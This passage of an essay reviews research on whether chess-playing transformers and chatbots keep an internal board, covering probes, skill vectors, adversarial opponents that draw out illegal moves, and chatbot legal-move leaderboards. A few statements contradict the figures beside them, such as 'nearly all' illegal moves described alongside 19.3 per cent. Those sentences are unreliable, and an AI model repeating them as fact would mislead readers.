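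| Model and opening | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The models scored much lower after random openings, falling to 16.7 per cent. At first sight, this looks like good evidence that they had learned only familiar patterns. Chance doesn't fully explain the fall, because making the results more random would pull the score towards 50 per cent.

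Karvonen has another explanation for the weak play after random openings. Chess-GPT learned to predict players' moves, not to win, and players who open with 20 aimless moves are probably weak, so a good predictor should continue with weak moves. *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* compares this with GPT-3, which answered nonsense questions with nonsense because such text usually continues that way. Two results support his explanation. The skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 games with random openings as the work of weak players, and the skill vector more than doubled the larger model's score after random openings. In normal games the vector added less than three points. Karvonen thinks there was little to gain in those games because the average player in the training data was already stronger than the model.

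However, the skill vector recovered only about half of the loss. Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether a better edit would recover the rest or whether the models struggle in unfamiliar positions. The 99.4 per cent figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe was trained on normal games and might label anything strange as weak play. Karvonen's explanation probably accounts for a good part of the fall, but not all of it. It also applies only to the quality of the moves. Weak players still have to play legal moves, so imitating them would not explain illegal ones.

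A later experiment supports the idea that a model can play badly without losing the information it needs to play well. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They chose positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ratings. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96 per cent accurate on average at every rating. The information about threats was still present when the model predicted a move that ignored them.

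Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into a move. In the lowest rating band, below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layer only on activations produced at the highest rating. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other concepts.

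Maia-2 receives the rating as an input, while Chess-GPT has to infer skill from the moves. Maia-2 also receives the board itself, so its results cannot show whether a model that reads only a game record keeps track of the pieces after a strange opening.

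## Objections: illegal moves in unfamiliar games and the disputed role of the probed board

A model can predict single steps well with a wrong picture of its domain, or with no picture at all. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns that hold six discs each, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game cannot make an illegal move in the first six turns. If both players choose at random, the chance of an illegal move on the fifteenth turn is only about 1 per cent.

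Vafa and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a generative model can score well on next steps even if its world model is wrong. They therefore tested whole sequences against the true rules, and the models they studied failed. A chess model can't reliably make legal moves by guessing at random, because most pairs of squares are not legal moves. But its board could still be wrong in positions unlike those it trained on. András Balogh and Márk Jelasity looked for such errors in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*.

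### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 GPT-2 models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on six collections of games. Three collections were random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three were 500,000 high-quality games and two sets that Karvonen had used: 16 million human games from Lichess and 8 million games that Stockfish played against engines of varying strength. They trained four models on each collection. One learned to predict the next token, and one learned to give equal probability to every legal continuation. For the other two, they used the same tasks but also trained a linear probe to predict the board.

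Each model then played Black against a program that makes only legal moves. If *s* is the game so far and *M* is the model's probability for a move, the program plays

*a*\* = the legal move *a* that maximises max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over all illegal replies *b*.

For each legal move, the opponent checks the probability the model would give its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The opponent succeeds if the model's top prediction is ever illegal. Each model played 1,000 games, starting from the first ten moves of games in its training data, with each player's turn counted as one move.

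None of the 24 models was sound. The 12 models trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but the program succeeded against each of them in many games. It succeeded 97.2 per cent of the time against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games and about 39 per cent of the time against the one trained on Lichess games, although the two models had almost identical legal-move rates of 99.86 and 99.85 per cent.

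The difference between those two models is much smaller if only illegal moves count as breaking the rules. Balogh and Jelasity also count cases where the model predicts the end of a game that isn't over. Against the model trained on random games, these cases made up 50.2 percentage points of the program's success rate, and illegal moves made up 44.5. Ending a game too early is clearly a mistake for that model, because all its training games ended by the rules. It is less clearly a mistake for the Lichess model, because 70 per cent of its training games stopped early, usually through a resignation or an agreed draw.

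Failure rates are also higher per game than per move. A player makes about 35 moves in an average Lichess game. If errors were independent, a model that makes legal moves 99.85 per cent of the time would make at least one illegal move in about 5 per cent of games of that length, even without a hostile opponent.

### Why skilled games hide gaps

Good players seriously consider only a few moves in most positions. A model trained on their games puts most of its probability on those few, which are nearly always legal. Its top prediction can be legal even if it is badly wrong about which other moves are. Training would not correct these errors, since skilled games contain neither terrible moves nor illegal ones. The model's sensible moves also tend to return the game to familiar positions. A model trained on random games lacks these advantages, because every legal move is equally likely and it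 has to separate all of them from the illegal ones.

Balogh and Jelasity tested this explanation by replacing the familiar openings with random legal moves. The table shows how often four kinds of opponent succeeded against the next-token model trained on Lichess games.

| How White chooses moves | 10 familiar moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To draw out an illegal reply | about 39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |
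| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The model's own most likely legal move | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
| To mislead the board probe | about 6% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 24.5% |

The longest random openings are longer than the familiar ones as well as stranger, and they were not compared with openings of 60 ordinary moves. Length probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because 20 random moves already raised the strongest opponent's success rate to 66.7 per cent. Walker and Lyons's networks, which were trained on the correct board after every move, also did worse in random games. The 28.7 per cent in the third row comes mostly from the model wrongly predicting that the game was over, which happened in 21.2 per cent of the games in that row. Only 3.0 per cent ended with an illegal move.

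An illegal move also doesn't always mean that the model has the wrong board. Balogh and Jelasity treated only two kinds of error as clear signs of a wrong board: moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece. The strongest opponent they tested more often led the model to make other errors, such as moving a blocked piece or moving a piece in an impossible direction. A model can also make these errors by misapplying the rules to a correct board, as the one that Mészáros and colleagues tested sometimes did.

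Many models also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each place in the record, and the vectors for later places had never been trained, so even a network with a perfect board would probably fail there. Balogh and Jelasity take the failures as a sign that the models have no abstract board that works at any length, but the untrained vectors make this evidence weaker than it seems. The researchers also trained 24 models with the LLaMA design, which handles place in the record differently, and some of these made legal moves beyond move 150. But the LLaMA models were no sounder overall. The strongest opponent beat the one trained on Lichess games 65.9 per cent of the time after familiar openings.

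### Whether the network uses the probed board

The same study challenges the claim that a chess model uses the board that probes read. If it did, an opponent that misleads the probe should often cause the model to make illegal moves. Balogh and Jelasity built an opponent that chooses the legal move that makes the probe's board most wrong. It increased the probe's errors, but it caused the Lichess model to make an illegal move in only about 6 per cent of games, less often than an opponent moving at random did.

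Making the probed board more accurate did little to improve the moves. Training the probe and the Lichess model together raised the share of squares the probe got right from 97.0 to almost 100 per cent. The legal-move rate stayed about the same, at 99.83 per cent, and the strongest opponent's success rate fell only from about 39 to 35 per cent.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the two tasks. For a given position, one gradient is the direction in which the last layer's 768 activations would have to change to improve the move prediction, and the other is the direction that would improve the probe's board. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine was between 0 and 0.034 for all 24 models. They conclude that the two tasks rely on independent parts of the representation.

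The researchers also checked whether the model's illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. Nearly all of them would have been if the network had applied the rules correctly to a wrong board that the probe could read. Only 19.3 per cent were legal on that board for the Lichess model, and 2.3 per cent for the version trained together with the probe. The probe's board was often correct even when the model's move was illegal. The evidence is less clear for the models trained on 500,000 games, where the share ranged from 26 to 58 per cent. The Lichess figure also rests on few cases, because the opponent used for this test induced an illegal move in only about 60 of 1,000 games.

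All of these measurements come from the last layer. Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect there, although his edits to a middle layer worked well. Davis and colleagues also found that edits worked best in the middle layers of a 12-layer chess model. By the last layer, the network has usually chosen a move, so any board that a probe can still read there may be left over from earlier layers. If so, misleading the probe would show little about the board the network used to choose its move.

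The probe may also cause some of the errors. It got 97.0 per cent of squares right, which is about two errors per board, but only 91.8 per cent of squares with pieces. It used fixed labels for white and black pieces, which made the board harder to read in the Othello work. An opponent that looks for positions where this probe fails may find the probe's mistakes instead of the network's. The error count also covers all 64 squares, although the legality of a move usually depends on only a few.

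The near-right angles are weak evidence for separate functions. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 1/√768, or 0.036, so values near zero are expected by default. Averaged over 10,000 games, random cosines should cancel out almost completely, so an average of 0.034 would even suggest a slight alignment. The two signals could also be nearly unrelated in a network that uses its board. Much of the error in predicting a human move comes from not knowing which of several good moves the player chose, and a more accurate board would not reduce that error.

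Comparing the papers suggests that their results are compatible, though neither reports this as a finding. A network could use a board in its middle layers, as the edits indicate, and still contain a board in its last layer that has little effect on the move. Balogh and Jelasity's results therefore do not show that the board in the middle layers is unused.

The role of the probed board remains partly disputed. In many cases where the model made an illegal move, a probe could read a board on which that move was illegal. The network had computed the relevant facts at some point but did not use them to choose its move. It may have computed them too late, or it may apply the rules inconsistently, as one would expect from a collection of local heuristics. The joint-training experiment is also evidence against the idea that a clearer board would by itself make a model play only legal moves.

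A more direct test would repeat the attack with probes in the middle layers. When the model chose an illegal move, researchers could correct the board in those layers and see whether the model then chose a legal one. The error came from a wrong board if the correction fixed the move, and from how the network used the board if the board was already right.

### Illegal moves by chatbots

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Gary Marcus argues that general-purpose chatbots' illegal chess moves show they have no world model, which he defines as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of things in some part of the world. The representation need not be complete, but it has to be trustworthy. In his view, chatbots get through the opening by imitating familiar games, then get lost as positions become less familiar. He gives the example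 of ChatGPT correctly explaining that a queen cannot jump over a knight and then making that kind of move in a game.

Yossi Kreinin (2025), in *LLMs aren't world models*, describes beating a chatbot by deliberately playing weak, unusual moves. Around move 10, it tried to move a knight that was not there. When he tried again in August 2025, the chatbot had lost track of the board by move 9. He argues that learning where the pieces are would only marginally improve a language model's ability to predict moves, so training does little to encourage it. In a Hacker News discussion of the article, he adds that a system that had learned what chess is should easily reach a legal-move rate of around 100 per cent.

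Chess-GPT answers one part of Kreinin's argument well, because it learned to represent the board from move prediction alone. Karvonen published his chess experiments the year before Marcus wrote that he knew of no such result in games more complicated than Othello. Neither point shows that a chatbot represents the board in a similar way.

The other side often cites GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023 and which is commonly rated at about 1800 Elo. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave it only the record of the game and asked for the next move. The model played at least a few thousand moves, some in positions that had never appeared online, and none were illegal. However, its success on puzzles fell by half when he replaced the original moves with a bizarre but legal sequence leading to the same position. Carlini suggests that the model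 may have been imitating weak players, as Karvonen later proposed for Chess-GPT, or the strange moves may have disrupted its representation of the board.

Newer chatbots make far fewer illegal moves, at least when given the position. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, by chessbenchllm, records how often models' first attempts were legal. The words in brackets show how much reasoning the model was set to do before answering.

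| Model | Legal on first attempt | Estimated Lichess rating | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 99.8% | 2243 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 99.5% | 1996 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 98.2% | 1867 | 11 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 99.6% | 1643 | 118 |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 100.0% | 1085 | 22 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 91.9% | 201 | 214 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 83.5% | −53 | 211 |

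Most of the best models of late 2026 have played few games, so their ratings are uncertain. At a legal-move rate of 99.5 per cent, a model making 40 moves per game would attempt an illegal move in about 18 per cent of games, assuming errors were independent. An experienced human player would do much better. But the leading models no longer start making illegal moves early in the game under these conditions, as chatbots have been said to do.

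Chessbenchllm gives the models a diagram and a text description of the current board on every turn, so these results do not measure state tracking. This may explain some of the differences between tests. Marcus quotes the computer scientist Mathieu Acher, who forced OpenAI's o3 into illegal moves after four and six moves. On the leaderboard, however, o3's first attempt at a move was legal 99.2 per cent of the time.

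In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested models on 500 well-known positions, 500 reached by 20 random moves and 500 with pieces scattered at random. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with little or no reasoning. All of them proposed illegal moves at sharply higher rates as positions became less familiar, even though they were given the board and the rules were the same. More reasoning improved their play, but each additional token brought a smaller relative gain in the least familiar positions.

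Evidence about following the board without seeing it is more limited. Harang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, became unreliable at writing out the board as games got longer. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5, in chess and other settings. Some of its chess questions hide the board and require the model to follow a long list of moves. Across all settings, leading models could nearly always read visible information but had difficulty tracking changes over many steps, and longer reasoning did not generally solve this. In simple grid-based worlds, for example, GPT-5.5 made errors on 0.4 per cent of questions about visible facts but 25.3 per cent of questions about the consequences of actions.

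GPT-6 Astra has also struggled with an unusual use of the rules, working out how a given position could have arisen. In *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), it failed 22 of 24 attempts without tools and 18 of 24 when it could run code. One model wrongly ruled out a game because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop, although the bishop could have passed before the pawn got there. Pricope chose most of the tasks partly because Astra had failed them, so these failure rates are not typical. The tasks also test search and proof more than the ability to follow a game.

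Illegal moves can have causes unrelated to chess. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of one benchmark's results that Claude wrote for a blogger, reports that a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8 per cent of the time, and 73 per cent when given a list of all legal moves. The summary presents this as proof that the model cannot keep track of the board. But the model doesn't need to keep track of the board to choose a move from a list, so the 27 per cent of moves that were still illegal must have another cause, such as a failure to follow instructions or the required format.

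Training and prompting may matter just as much. On chessbenchllm, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's first attempt at a move was legal 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 per cent for its chat counterpart, GPT-3.5-turbo. An illegal move in a conversation is therefore poor evidence about what the underlying network can represent.

Legal moves are not conclusive either. A chatbot that reasons before answering can write out the position and update it in text, so it may play correctly without keeping a full board in its activations. Chess-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a usable board when all of the training data is chess, but chess is a small part of a chatbot's training data, and further training shapes how the chatbot answers. Neither Chess-GPT's success nor the failures of the models that Balogh and Jelasity trained can therefore establish whether chatbots have such a board.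 To find out, researchers would need access to the chatbots' activations so that they could run the same probes and edits on them.
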